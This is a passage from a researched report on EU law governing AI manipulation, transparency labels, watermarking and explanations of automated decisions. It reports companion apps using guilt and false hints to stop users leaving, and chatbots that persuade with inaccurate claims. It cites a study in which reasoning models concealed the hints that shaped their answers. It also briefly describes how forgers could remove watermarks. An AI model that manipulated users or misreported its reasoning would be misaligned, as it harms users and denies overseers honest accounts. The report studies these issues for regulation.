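| An AI toy sets children increasingly risky challenges to keep them playing | Yes | It exploits their age and could injure them |
| A therapeutic chatbot pushes people with cognitive disabilities to buy expensive medical products | Yes | It exploits their disability for money |
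| An algorithm targets people in low-income postcodes with advertisements for predatory financial products | Yes | It exploits their economic situation |
| A chatbot imitates a relative's voice to scam someone | Yes | It deceives the victim and causes serious loss |
| A music service detects listeners' moods and suggests matching songs, while limiting depressing ones | No | Significant harm is unlikely |
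| A chatbot produces false statements by mistake, after its provider has warned users and added safeguards | Usually not | The errors are incidental |

The bank's loan offer resembles the third example, but living in a poor neighbourhood is a more lasting condition than having an empty account two days before payday. An authority would have to decide whether a temporary shortage counts as a "specific" economic situation. It would also need to know how expensive the loan was and how many customers ended up in debt they could not repay.

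According to the guidelines, lawful persuasion is transparent and respects people's autonomy. It may appeal to emotions if the information is accurate. The law firm briefing *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, from Arthur Cox, gives transparent personalised recommendations as an example. The distinction between persuasion and manipulation helps with easy cases but is partly circular, because the guidelines describe manipulation as influence that undermines autonomy and persuasion as influence that respects it. A loan offer with accurate terms but an undisclosed reason for its timing has features of both.

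Neither ban requires intent. The guidelines explain that an AI system may learn manipulative techniques from its training data or from human feedback that rewards them. If the law required intent, a company could profit from manipulation as long as nobody had asked for it. The Commission applies the word "purposefully" in Article 5(1)(a), which seems to imply intent, to the technique's objective aim rather than to anyone's state of mind. However, incidental manipulative behaviour falls outside the ban if the provider took appropriate measures against likely harm.

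The guidelines are not binding. Germany's regulator also stresses, in the Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices*, that each case needs its own assessment.

### The dispute over the threshold

Critics think these conditions do not cover most everyday manipulation. The Future of Privacy Forum calls the threshold high and some of its elements highly subjective. A shop that uses AI to create a fake countdown timer may cost each customer only €10, and an app may keep each user up only half an hour longer. Each practice affects millions of people, but neither obviously causes significant harm.

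Manipulation is also hard to prove, because nobody can observe what an individual customer would have decided without the technique. An experiment can compare large groups, but the company has the users and records needed to run one, while the authority usually has only complaints. The Act reduces this problem somewhat by accepting likely harm and a plausible causal link, so an authority does not have to wait until someone is harmed. It could also rely on the company's own tests, if it knew to ask for them.

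The Commission wants the bans read narrowly because they carry the Act's highest fines and interfere most with other people's freedom. This is reasonable, since a ban on every influence that makes a decision worse would prohibit much ordinary advertising, and companies facing a fine of 7% of turnover would probably avoid harmless personalisation too.

Defenders add that other laws cover the rest. Consumer law prohibits misleading and aggressive practices. The Digital Services Act, the Union's law on online services, forbids online platforms from designing interfaces that deceive or manipulate their users. Data protection law requires companies to handle personal data fairly, even when unfair handling would not cause significant harm. The Irish data protection authority applied that principle when it found that TikTok had nudged children towards public settings. TikTok has challenged the findings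 before the Court of Justice.

But each of these laws has limits. Consumer law covers only the commercial decisions people make as consumers. It would not cover an AI system that manipulates a surgeon into choosing one operation over another, an example given by the Future of Privacy Forum. The Digital Services Act's rule applies only to platforms, and only where consumer and data protection law do not.

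The retailer's chatbot, which falsely tells job applicants that interview places are filling fast, shows how a deceptive practice can escape the rules on manipulation. Finishing a form in a hurry rarely causes significant harm, the applicants are not buying anything, and the retailer's recruitment site is unlikely to count as an online platform. Data protection law may still help, because the false message leads applicants to hand over personal data, but that law was not written for such cases.

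### What the Digital Fairness Act would add

On 11 November 2026 the European Commission proposed replacing the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive with a regulation that would apply directly in every member state. The Commission argues in its *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) that the directive predates the attention economy, personalisation and in-app purchases. A review of consumer law had found the existing directives still necessary but identified gaps.

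By 12 November neither Parliament nor the Council had taken a position on the proposal (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, *The Digital Fairness Act*, 2026), and on 1 December it was still a proposal (Fernandes and Palumbo, *From Buzzword to Legal Category*, 2026). Its rules would apply 12 months after entry into force, so consumers are unlikely to benefit before 2028.

Article 10 would prohibit any trader from running an online interface that is likely to deceive or manipulate consumers, whether or not it causes significant harm. An annex would ban ten "dark patterns" (deceptive designs) outright, including fake notifications and repeated attempts to make people reverse a decision. The Commission could add to the list without new legislation. It could also fine companies up to 6% of their worldwide turnover in some cross-border cases.

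The proposal is milder on addictive design. Article 17 covers autoplay, endless scrolling and some AI interactions, but mostly requires companies to provide an off switch. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, objects that this leaves users to protect themselves. She works for European Digital Rights, a group that campaigned for the law. The Commission considered requiring these features to be off by default, but decided against it partly because it would disrupt business models and the consumer experience. She replies that 58% of consultation respondents who supported action on addictive design wanted people to opt in. That figure is weak evidence of public opinion because it excludes everyone who opposed action or did not respond. Her comparison with cookie banners is more convincing, because people who have to refuse the same thing on every website tend to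 stop trying.

The proposal would also do less about the bank's loan offer than the Commission once suggested. According to Lewis Silkin's *European Commission consults on Digital Fairness Act* (2025), the Commission's 2025 consultation gave advertising that exploits financial challenges or negative mental states as an example of a problem. The preferred option in its impact assessment included a ban on personalised advertising that exploits vulnerabilities, but the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog notes that the ban is missing from Article 12, which covers only profiling of minors and profiling with special categories of data. A bank balance is not in a special category. The customer could still argue that the offer was unfair under the general rules, which would recognise vulnerability caused by personal circumstances, a clarification that *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise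 of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) welcomes. But the circumstances would have to be grave enough to impair her judgement, and being short of money for a few days might not be.

Companies opposed the plan before it appeared. The European Policy Centre's *The new EU Digital Fairness Act needs teeth* reports that Apple, Google and TikTok told the consultation that existing law already addresses these harms. In March 2026 the industry association DIGITALEUROPE (2026) asked the Commission to pause and enforce existing rules first. It pointed out that the Commission's own Regulatory Scrutiny Board had found the evidence for the proposal not robust enough. Domínguez de Olazábal accepts that existing law often prohibits dark patterns, but concludes that new rules are needed. The patterns have spread anyway, partly because regulators must prove unfairness through a complex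 assessment each time. If that is the obstacle, a blacklist is a sensible remedy, since an authority has to prove only that the company used a listed design.

### Political persuasion by chatbots

Experiments can show how strongly AI influences people, but they rarely measure everything that is legally relevant. The largest such study is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), by Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues. In three experiments, 76,977 people in the United Kingdom stated their views on one of 707 political issues, and most of them then talked to one of 19 language models set up to change their minds. The researchers measured agreement on a scale from 0 to 100 and checked the accuracy of 466,769 claims the models made.

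Training a model to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, and changing its instructions made it up to 27% more persuasive. The most persuasive combination shifted people's views by about 16 points on average. Conversations persuaded people more than a written message did, and more than a third of the effect remained a month later. Tailoring the arguments to the individual added less than one point. The most effective method was to fill the conversation with facts and evidence, but the changes that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

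The results don't fit neatly into any of the philosophical accounts. An argument full of evidence engages a person's reason, which is what persuasion is supposed to do. But if much of the evidence is false, she reasons well from bad premises that she has no time to check. Careful thinking protects her less as models get better at producing plausible evidence.

A campaign that used such a chatbot might not break Article 5(1)(a). Its objective of changing people's minds is clear, and false claims could count as a deceptive technique. The provider could call them incidental errors, but this defence would be weak if its own tests showed that training for persuasion had increased them. The other conditions are harder to meet. The experiments measured opinions, not votes or other decisions, and a changed opinion on a political issue is not obviously a significant harm. The Future of Privacy Forum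 thinks that political targeting could have a significant effect on citizens without causing significant harm in the AI Act's sense. The Digital Fairness Act would not apply, because it covers only commercial practices.

A smaller experiment gives more reason to worry about personalisation. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Francesco Salvi and colleagues (2025) had 900 people debate online against either another person or the model. When GPT-4 received basic facts about its opponent, such as age, education and political leaning, it was more persuasive than a human opponent in 64% of the debates where the two were not equally persuasive. Without those facts, it had no clear advantage. The two studies used different formats and comparisons, so they don't strictly contradict each other, but Hackenburg and colleagues tested far more people, issues and models. Newer models have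 since overtaken those used in both studies.

### Companion apps that discourage leaving

In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and two colleagues studied how companion apps respond when users try to leave. They collected popular apps' replies to 1,200 farewells. On average, the apps used an emotional tactic in 37% of their replies. Some replies were meant to make the user feel guilty, some hinted at something the user would miss, and some described the chatbot physically holding the user back. The wellness app Flourish used none of these tactics, so a companion app can evidently work without them.

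The researchers then tested such replies in experiments with 3,300 adults in the United States. After a chat, participants said goodbye and received either a plain farewell or one of the tactics. The tactics increased engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times. People who get a plain farewell have little reason to write more, so even a few extra messages would produce a ratio that large. Participants mostly stayed because they were curious or angry, not because they enjoyed the conversation. In a further experiment, the tactics made people more likely to feel manipulated and to want to stop using the app.

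This practice comes closer to meeting the legal test than the political chatbots do. Guilt and false hints are plausible examples of manipulative or deceptive techniques. The participants had decided to leave, and the random assignment shows that the replies caused some of them to stay. It is debatable whether a few more minutes amount to a material distortion. The experiments did not show significant harm, so the practice as measured would probably be legal under Article 5(1)(a). Article 5(1)(b) would apply only if the app exploited age, disability or a social or economic situation, and loneliness by itself is none of these.

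The harm could build up over months, and under the guidelines, authorities should consider cumulative effects. Roeingh (2026), in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*, describes a companion that tells a child it missed them and promises to always be there. No single message looks harmful, but together the messages may lead the child to rely on the app instead of on other people. An experiment with one short chat can't detect this. *Ethical and Legal Complexities of Regulating Companion AI Chatbots* argues that companion apps need their own theory of harm, one that examines how companies make money from intimacy.

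Consumer law already offers a better route. Sibony and colleagues explain that continuing to use a service counts as a commercial decision, and the Digital Fairness Act would write this interpretation into law. An authority could then treat a guilt-inducing reply as an unfair practice without proving significant harm. The proposed ban on repeated attempts to reverse a decision might also cover such a reply, if a chatbot's message counts as part of the interface.

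On 17 September 2026, the Commission proposed stricter rules to protect children in the KIDS Act. Providers of companion apps and general chatbots that minors can use would have to avoid simulating relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". Roeingh doubts that anyone can say in advance where attachment ends and dependency begins. He also notes that the way developers train language models can produce warm, agreeable replies, and the relevant article does not expressly address this.

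### When the same data help and exploit

A bank that can see a customer running short of money could warn her before a payment fails, or offer her a cheaper way to borrow. It could also use the same data and much the same prediction to sell her an expensive loan. Banning the bank from detecting financial distress would prevent both the help and the exploitation. Restricting what the bank may do with the knowledge would keep the benefit, but this would be harder to enforce because an authority would have to examine the offers as well as the data.

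Roeingh describes a similar problem with memory in companion apps. The KIDS Act would generally stop chatbots from reusing what a minor told them in earlier conversations, since memory makes a companion feel like someone who knows the child. But a chatbot could miss a warning sign if it forgot that a child had mentioned suicide the night before, so the proposal allows reuse where safety requires it. This exception is sensible, but it requires the provider to keep sensitive information and decide which memories concern safety.

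Companies can also claim not to know who is vulnerable. The Digital Fairness Act would restrict personalised prices only if a trader knew "with reasonable certainty" that a customer was a minor or vulnerable, and would not require the trader to collect more data to find out. This protects privacy, but a company could avoid the restriction by never inferring that a customer is vulnerable, while still using a pricing model that responds to the customer's behaviour.

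*Digital Fairness Act* (Albert, Sax and Helberger, 2026) traces manipulative design to business models that depend on engagement. If a company earns more the longer people stay, it will use tests to find whatever keeps them there, whether or not they are glad of it afterwards. A bank could instead measure how many customers repay their loans without difficulty, and an app maker could measure how many users say a week later that their time was well spent. These measures would not settle every case, but they would help a company tell whether personalisation helps its customers or only makes money.

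## What transparency gives people

A customer who learns that her bank's app timed a loan offer for when her account was empty can treat the offer more warily. Whether she can do anything else depends on what the bank tells her. Transparency in the AI Act covers at least four kinds of information, which go to different people.

| Information | Article | Who tells whom | What the recipient can do |
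|---|---|---|---|
| A person is facing an AI | 50(1), 50(3), 26(11) | Providers build the notice into chatbots. Deployers tell people whose emotions or bodies a system analyses, or about whom a high-risk system helps to decide | Adjust their trust, look for a human or leave |
| AI made or altered some content | 50(2), 50(4) | Providers mark output for detection software. Deployers label deepfakes and some texts for the public | Check the origin before believing or sharing it |
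| How a system works and what it did | 11 to 13 | Providers give deployers instructions, and keep documents and logs that authorities can demand | Use the system properly, or investigate it |
| Why a decision went against someone | 86 | Deployers explain it to the affected person on request | Correct a mistake or contest the decision |

Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026, but Articles 11 to 13 and 26 won't apply to hiring, credit and other listed uses until December 2027. Article 13 will then oblige providers to give deployers instructions that explain what a system is for, how accurate it is, what its known risks are and how to oversee it. The Norwegian marketplace that could not answer ALTAI's questions about its ready-made recommender lacked this kind of information. But the instructions go to the company that uses the system, so the retailer's applicants would not see them.

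For now, the retailer must tell applicants about its chatbot, but Article 50 does not require it to mention the tool that ranks them. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) exclude systems that support decisions in the background, since applicants do not interact with them. From December 2027, Article 26(11) will require the retailer to tell applicants about the ranking tool too. Until then, applicants depend on data protection law, which requires notice mainly for fully automated decisions.

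### What Article 50 requires

| Paragraph | Duty | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| 50(1) | Providers design interactive systems so that people know they are dealing with an AI | This is obvious, or the law authorises the system for fighting crime (but not if the public uses it to report crimes) |
| 50(2) | Providers mark AI-generated or altered audio, images, video and text so that software can detect them | Standard editing, changes that are not substantial, and authorised crime-fighting |
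| 50(3) | Deployers inform people exposed to emotion recognition or biometric categorisation | Permitted crime-fighting |
| 50(4) | Deployers disclose deepfakes, and AI text that informs the public on matters of public interest | Authorised crime-fighting. Text needs no label if a human has reviewed it and someone holds editorial responsibility |

The exception for obvious cases is narrow. A provider must consider everyone who is likely to use the system, including people outside its target audience. The exception applies only if an average member of that group, reasonably well-informed and observant, would have almost no doubt that they are dealing with an AI. A coding assistant that only professional developers can use would qualify, but a helpdesk chatbot for the general public would not, because its users may include children and people who know little about AI. The retailer's chatbot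 therefore needs a notice. The word "assistant" alone is too vague, and a line in the terms and conditions would not be enough.

A single notice at the start is usually enough, but the European Commission expects reminders in riskier settings, such as companion apps and financial advice. An AI agent must also disclose whom it acts for. If the retailer let an agent email applicants, the agent would have to tell each of them that it was an AI writing for the retailer. These disclosures would not entitle applicants to speak to a person instead.

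The Act defines a deepfake as audio or imagery made or altered by AI that resembles real people, things or events and would falsely seem authentic. The guidelines interpret "real" to include anything that could plausibly exist, so an invented but realistic influencer counts, while a sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower does not. Deepfakes in films and satire need only a discreet disclosure that doesn't spoil the work.

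The duty to label deepfakes has a large gap because it applies only to deployers, which excludes people who post deepfakes on social media for purely personal reasons. Viewers can then find a deepfake's origin only by checking for the provider's hidden mark. Other laws, such as those on defamation or intimate images, still apply to the person who posts it.

Providers of generative systems already on the market before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December to mark their output and make it detectable. This grace period covered only the marking duty in Article 50(2), and providers of newer systems had to comply immediately. Deployers got no extra time to label deepfakes, and from August even old chatbots had to identify themselves as AI. Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, notes that providers who still don't mark their output now risk a fine.

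The guidelines were not yet final when the law began to apply. The Commission approved their content on 20 July 2026, but according to the European Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026), they would apply only after formal adoption, once all language versions were available. The web page for the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), updated on 5 November, offers them in all 24 official EU languages except Romanian. It describes them as adopted but gives no date of formal adoption. The uncertainty has little practical effect, since the guidelines are not binding and only the Court of Justice can settle what Article 50 means.

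### Why one mark is not enough

Article 50(2) requires marks to be effective, reliable, robust and interoperable, as far as is technically feasible. This means that people must be able to understand the result of a check, the check must rarely be wrong, the mark must survive editing and attacks, and detection must work across different companies' systems. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), which independent experts drafted, is based on the view that no single technique can usually meet all four requirements for content that circulates online. It therefore requires at least two layers of marking for images, audio, video, and text in files such as PDFs.

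One layer is metadata, information attached to the file that records its AI origin. The provider signs the metadata digitally so software can detect tampering. Metadata can hold precise details and already has a common standard, but a screenshot copies the picture without it. The other layer is an imperceptible watermark in the content itself, such as in the pixels. A watermark can survive a screenshot, but it usually holds less information, and companies' detectors do not yet work together. Signatories have until 2 February 2027 to make the detectors interoperable.

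Text in a chat window has no file to which anyone could attach metadata, so it gets only a watermark. In the method that John Kirchenbauer, Jonas Geiping and colleagues published as *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023), a secret key divides the vocabulary into "green" and "red" words before the model chooses each word. The model slightly favours green ones. A detector with the key then counts them. If half the vocabulary is green, and *g* of the *T* words in a text are green, the test statistic is:

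*z* = (*g* − *T*/2) / √(*T*/4)

An unmarked text of 200 words would contain about 100 green words on average. If the detector finds 130, *z* is about 4.2, and chance would produce at least that many in fewer than one in 50,000 unmarked texts. The same share in a text of 20 words is 13 green words, which gives a *z* of only 1.3, and chance would produce at least that many in about one in eight unmarked texts. This is why the Code exempts texts of fewer than 200 tokens, the words or pieces of words that models process. Rewriting a longer text also weakens the signal.

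When Anthropic announced how it would watermark text from its Claude models, some people claimed that watermarking makes AI writing worse. Experts rejected this claim, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026). The best public evidence supports the experts. In *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*, Sumanth Dathathri and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024) compared users' ratings of nearly 20 million Gemini responses and found no loss of quality from their own watermarking method.

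Morais Leitão's *Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) reports that the Commission found the Code adequate on 8 July 2026 and that the AI Board, which represents the member states, agreed the next day. Signing is voluntary and does not prove compliance, but authorities will mainly check whether signatories keep their promises. By 18 November, 266 organisations had signed at least one part, according to the European Commission (2026). The 103 signatories of the part on marking include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI.

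Garina (2026), in *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained*, points out that there are no common benchmarks for marks yet, so providers will begin by testing their own marks with their own methods. The Code requires low error rates but sets no maximum. Even a perfect mark would identify only content from systems that apply it. Failing to detect a mark does not prove that a person made the picture, because a forger can remove marks or use a system that doesn't apply them.

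### Labels and belief

Under the Code, a label shows where content came from, not whether it is trustworthy, but readers may not make that distinction. In *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2026), Sandra Höltervennhoff and colleagues held five focus groups, in which people thought labels would be helpful. The researchers then tested labels in a survey of 1,342 people (Horst Görtz Institute, *AI labels in practice*). Participants from the United States and the EU judged true and false claims shown with either human-made or AI-generated images.

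Labelling AI-generated images made people less likely to believe false claims shown with them, as legislators want, but also less likely to believe true ones. It also made false claims with human-made images seem more credible, apparently because people took a missing label as a sign of truth. This side effect is serious because people can mislead others without AI, for example by putting a false caption on an old photograph, and such images get no label.

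Labels on written arguments seem to have less effect. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Isabel Gallegos and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans AI-written messages about public policies. They told some that an AI had written the message, told others that a human expert had, and told the rest nothing about the author. The messages shifted opinions by 9.74 percentage points on average. Nearly 95% of those who saw a label believed it, yet the labels had no significant effect on opinions, judgements of accuracy or willingness to share.

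The two results are compatible. A photograph is evidence that something happened, and it loses that value if AI generated it. An argument for paying student athletes is equally good or bad whoever wrote it, so readers had little reason to change their minds when they learned its origin. Labels therefore offer little protection against chatbots that persuade with plausible but false facts, which readers would still have to check themselves.

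*Labeling AI-generated media online* (Chloe Wittenberg and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence in favour of labels. In two experiments with 7,579 Americans, every label tested reduced belief in the claims of a social media post. Labels that mentioned only the use of AI had little effect on whether people intended to engage with the post, so a warning that content may mislead could be better at stopping its spread. Article 50 requires only disclosure of AI origin.

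The Union's own label consists of the letters "AI", with the word "generated" or "modified" where appropriate. In user tests in several member states, the added word made the icon clearer and easier to notice. Whether this makes it a good label depends on its purpose, a question that AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, says is often overlooked. A clear icon lets people know what they are looking at, but the experiments suggest that, as a way to reduce false beliefs, it helps with some content and does harm with other content.

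### The cost of admitting to AI

People who disclose their use of AI also risk losing trust. *The transparency dilemma*, by Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann (2025), reports 13 experiments in which participants judged professors, managers, analysts, designers and investment funds. Participants consistently placed less trust in those who disclosed using AI than in those who did not. Neither rewording the disclosure nor making it mandatory removed the effect. The loss of trust was smaller among people with a favourable view of technology. Schilke and Reimann attribute it to a feeling that using AI for such work is not quite legitimate.

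This gives companies a reason not to disclose their use of AI. But in the same research, people were trusted even less when someone else exposed their use of AI. Disclosure is therefore safer if discovery is likely, and effective detection tools would make discovery more likely.

Advertising is a counterexample. A study of 900 Americans compared unlabelled video advertisements with versions carrying one of three text labels or an icon. TV Technology's *Study* reports that the labels did not hurt the performance of well-made advertisements. Viewers may not care who made an advertisement as long as they enjoy it, whereas a student expects a professor to read her essay personally. The trust penalty probably depends on whether people think they are owed a human's effort.

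Publishers can use the exception for human review to avoid labelling text. The European Commission requires at least fact-checking by someone who knows the subject, so a spell-check is not enough. Readers may gain more from a checked article than from a label on an unchecked one. But the Code does not require publishers to document the review of each text, so an authority would struggle to prove that an editor had only skimmed it.

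### The right to an explanation

Someone whom a bank has already turned down needs an explanation, which a notice or label does not provide. Data protection law gives her a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" if the decision was fully automated and had serious effects. The Court of Justice explained what that phrase means in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, decided on 27 February 2025.

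An Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract based on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet, which would not fully explain the result. The Court held that the customer could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their personal data. Neither a complex formula, which few people could understand, nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. Dun & Bradstreet might instead show how much different personal data would have changed the result.

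The retailer could also tell an applicant that she ranked 45th but would have ranked 14th without a two-year career break. If she had never taken a break, she could correct the record. If she had taken one to look after a child, she would have some initial evidence for a claim of indirect discrimination. She could act on this explanation even though it would reveal little about the rest of the model.

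Dun & Bradstreet had argued that its method was a trade secret, and Austrian law generally denied access to information that would reveal one. The Court rejected this blanket exclusion. A company that claims secrecy must now give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests of both sides and decides how much the person may see. The procedure is slow, however, and someone who wants a phone contract may not think it worth the trouble.

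Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions that data protection law doesn't cover. It applies when a deployer bases a decision on the output of a listed high-risk system, even if a person made the final choice. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then ask the deployer for a clear explanation of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. Systems for critical infrastructure are exempt, and the right applies only where other Union law doesn't already provide it.

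Because a recruiter read the applications of the 20 people on the shortlist, the retailer could argue that no machine decided alone. Under Article 86, it would still owe an explanation to those it rejected. But Article 86 depends on the rules that classify systems as high-risk. The 2026 amendment postponed those rules, so applicants probably can't rely on Article 86 before December 2027.

### When explanations mislead

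Explanations for the people who use an AI are meant instead to help them notice its mistakes. In the Joint Research Centre's hiring experiment, overseers saw a grade for each of an applicant's traits but still failed to prevent some discrimination. Other research suggests that explanations can even make mistakes harder to spot.

Sunnie Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, had 308 people answer factual questions with help from an AI. When the AI explained its answers, people relied on them more, whether the answers were right or wrong. Fluent explanations made wrong answers look well founded. People relied less on wrong answers when the AI gave sources or its explanation contradicted itself, because both gave them something to check.

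*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2023) reports five studies in which 731 people worked with a simulated AI to find the way out of a maze. Explanations reduced their reliance on wrong advice when the task was hard and the explanation made checking the advice much easier than solving the maze themselves. A good explanation therefore makes advice easier to check. For example, a recruiter can quickly check the claim that an applicant lacks a required licence, but not the claim that he has "strong leadership potential".

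An explanation may also be false. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues (2025) added hints to questions and examined cases where a hint had changed a model's answer. In those cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 39% of the time. Newer models have replaced both, but the experiment shows why nobody should take a model's own account of its reasons on trust. If the retailer replaced its tool with a language model, the model could write each applicant a polite explanation that left out the career break. Because the Court requires the principles "actually applied", the retailer would not be able to rely on that explanation unless someone had tested it.

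### Secrecy, gaming and privacy

Transparency can conflict with security, which gives companies a better reason for some secrecy than protecting a business advantage. With unlimited access to a watermark detector, a forger could keep editing a fake until the detector no longer found the watermark. The Code therefore lets providers control access where openness would endanger the marks, and suggests limiting the number of checks. It also lets them restrict the detection of watermarks in free-form text to verified experts, such as journalists and researchers, because false results might mislead the public.

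People can also game a rule once they know it. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020), by Daniel Björkegren, Joshua Blumenstock and Samsun Knight, reports a large field experiment on this problem in Kenya. Their method estimates how easily people can change each behaviour and gives less weight to what is easy to fake. When people knew the rules, rules built this way outperformed ordinary ones. Gaming is a problem, but it does not always justify secrecy. If applicants learn that the retailer values a management qualification and some earn one, the retailer has lost nothing. Explaining a decision to one person afterwards also reveals much less than publishing the whole model.

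Marks and explanations can also expose private information. A mark that identified the creator of each image would help the police trace forgers, but it would also help a government trace dissidents. The European Commission therefore wants marks to show how content originated, not who made it. People who upload private photographs to a detector also need protection, so the Code requires providers to delete the photographs immediately after the check. Explanations can reveal other people's data, for example if the retailer compares a rejected applicant with the person it hired. The Court of Justice applies the same procedure as for trade secrets, in which an authority or court weighs the interests. These solutions reduce the conflict between transparency and privacy but don't remove it, since a mark that reveals nothing about an image's creator doesn't help a victim find out whom to sue.

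### Whether explainable models are less accurate

In *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions and use interpretable models instead*, Cynthia Rudin (2019) argued that simple models are often as accurate as complex ones when the data has meaningful categories, such as age or number of previous convictions. She was disputing a claim companies often make, that they could explain their decisions better only by using a simpler and less accurate model. She also warned that a separate explanation of a complex model can be wrong, since a fully accurate explanation would have to reproduce the model.

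Recent work largely supports her on data that fit into a table. Sven Kruschel and colleagues (2025), in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, compared seven common machine learning models with seven generalised additive models on 20 data sets. An additive model adds up a separate contribution from each factor, such as income, so anyone can plot how each factor affects the result. After 68,500 runs, the researchers found no strict trade-off between accuracy and interpretability.

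*Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model* (Hollmann et al., 2025) offers contrary evidence. Its complex model, TabPFN, clearly outperformed earlier methods on tables of up to 10,000 rows, so a trade-off between simplicity and accuracy may reappear as complex models improve. The trade-off is also much harder to avoid with images and free text, where no short list of factors captures what matters. A bank that scores loan applicants on income and debts should have to test a simple model before claiming that accuracy requires a complex one. A hospital that looks for tumours on scans has a stronger case for using a complex model.

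A model that people can read may still treat them unfairly. Amsterdam's Smart Check was an "explainable boosting machine", a kind of additive model. The city could see how each fact affected an applicant's score, but could not tell from this why the model's bias had reversed.

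## How collisions between the values are decided

The four values can conflict with each other, with privacy, and with public aims such as catching fraud. The retailer can't test for ethnic bias without sensitive data, and a credit agency may be unable to explain a score without revealing a trade secret. Better design sometimes removes the conflict. When it doesn't, someone has to decide which value to limit and how far, and the people who lose out will want to know who decided and why.

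### What the 2019 Guidelines advise

In the full text of the 2019 Guidelines, the expert group acknowledged that the seven requirements can conflict and that there is no fixed solution. The European Commission's summary lists the requirements but doesn't mention these conflicts. The group wanted developers to rely on evidence and reasoning instead of intuition. An organisation should identify the interests at stake, assess the risk to fundamental rights, record its choice and reasons, and review the choice later. If no option is ethically acceptable, it should not use the system in that form. The group also considered some rights, such as human dignity, to be absolute, so that no benefit can outweigh them.

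The group's example was predictive policing, in which software forecasts where crimes will happen or who will commit them. This may prevent harm, but the surveillance limits people's liberty and privacy. Suppose a police force wants to forecast burglaries street by street, using crime reports and the movements of mobile phones. To follow the Guidelines, it might test how much the phone data improve the forecasts, estimate how many innocent people its officers would stop, and record why it thinks the gain is worth the intrusion.

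The record is useful because critics can challenge a bad reason only if they know about it. But the police force would be judging its own plan, with no guidance on how much surveillance a given reduction in burglary would justify. The exception for dignity may not help much either, since few police forces would conclude that their own plan violates anyone's dignity. *The Role and Limits of Principles in AI Ethics* (Whittlestone, Nyrup and colleagues, 2019) compares AI ethics with bioethics, argues that agreeing on principles is only a starting point, and calls for more work on the tensions between them.

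### The proportionality test

Courts follow a stricter procedure. Most rights in the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights can be limited, but only under the conditions in *Article 52*. A measure must meet every condition, so even a very important aim can't make up for the lack of a legal basis. The table applies the usual steps to the burglary forecasts.

| Step | Condition | The burglary forecasts |
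|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Legislation defines how far the interference may go | A law would have to specify the data, the offences and the safeguards. An internal police policy would not be enough |
| Essence | The core of the right remains intact | Phone records that reveal people's whole private lives might fail here |
| Legitimate aim | The measure serves a recognised general interest or protects other people's rights | Preventing burglary qualifies |
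| Suitability | The measure helps to achieve the aim | The forecasts must help to prevent burglaries, but need not always be right |
| Necessity | No less intrusive measure would work as well | The phone data would have to go if crime reports alone gave equally good forecasts |
| Balance | The aim is important enough to justify so serious an interference | Even useful forecasts might not justify tracking everyone in a city |

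Necessity is tested before balance, so the police can't defend phone tracking by describing the suffering that burglary causes if a milder method would prevent as much of that suffering. The EDPS (2020) has published an eight-step guide to the test for people who plan to process personal data. Planners start by describing the measure factually and listing the rights it limits, before they defend it.

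Balance is the least predictable step, but earlier judgments give some guidance. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union, fighting serious crime can justify a serious interference with privacy, while fighting crime in general can justify only a minor one. The police force would therefore have to show that the burglaries it wants to prevent count as serious crime, even if its forecasts are accurate.

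The AI Act already prohibits predicting that someone will commit a crime solely from their profile or personality traits. It does not prohibit forecasts about streets, so courts would still have to apply the test to those.

The retailer doesn't have to apply this test directly to its ranking tool, but similar conditions appear in laws that do bind it, such as the rules on justifying indirect discrimination and on using sensitive data to detect bias.

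### A fraud model that nobody could check

The Dutch government used a system called SyRI (Systeem Risico Indicatie) to look for fraud in benefits, allowances and taxes. Public bodies pooled their data on people's work, fines, property, housing and much else. A risk model then gave points for each warning sign, with more points for rarer ones, and anyone above a threshold became a potential hit. Analysts reviewed the hits, and the minister could then issue a risk report marking someone as worth investigating. The report could stay on file for two years, and no one had to tell the person about it.

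The Hague District Court, in *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020), ruled that the legislation violated the right to private life under Article 8 of the Convention, which involves a test much like the Charter's. The judges accepted most of the government's argument, including that fighting fraud was a legitimate and pressing aim, since the government put welfare fraud alone at between €500 million and €1 billion. They also rejected the claim that the government had to prove beforehand that SyRI worked.

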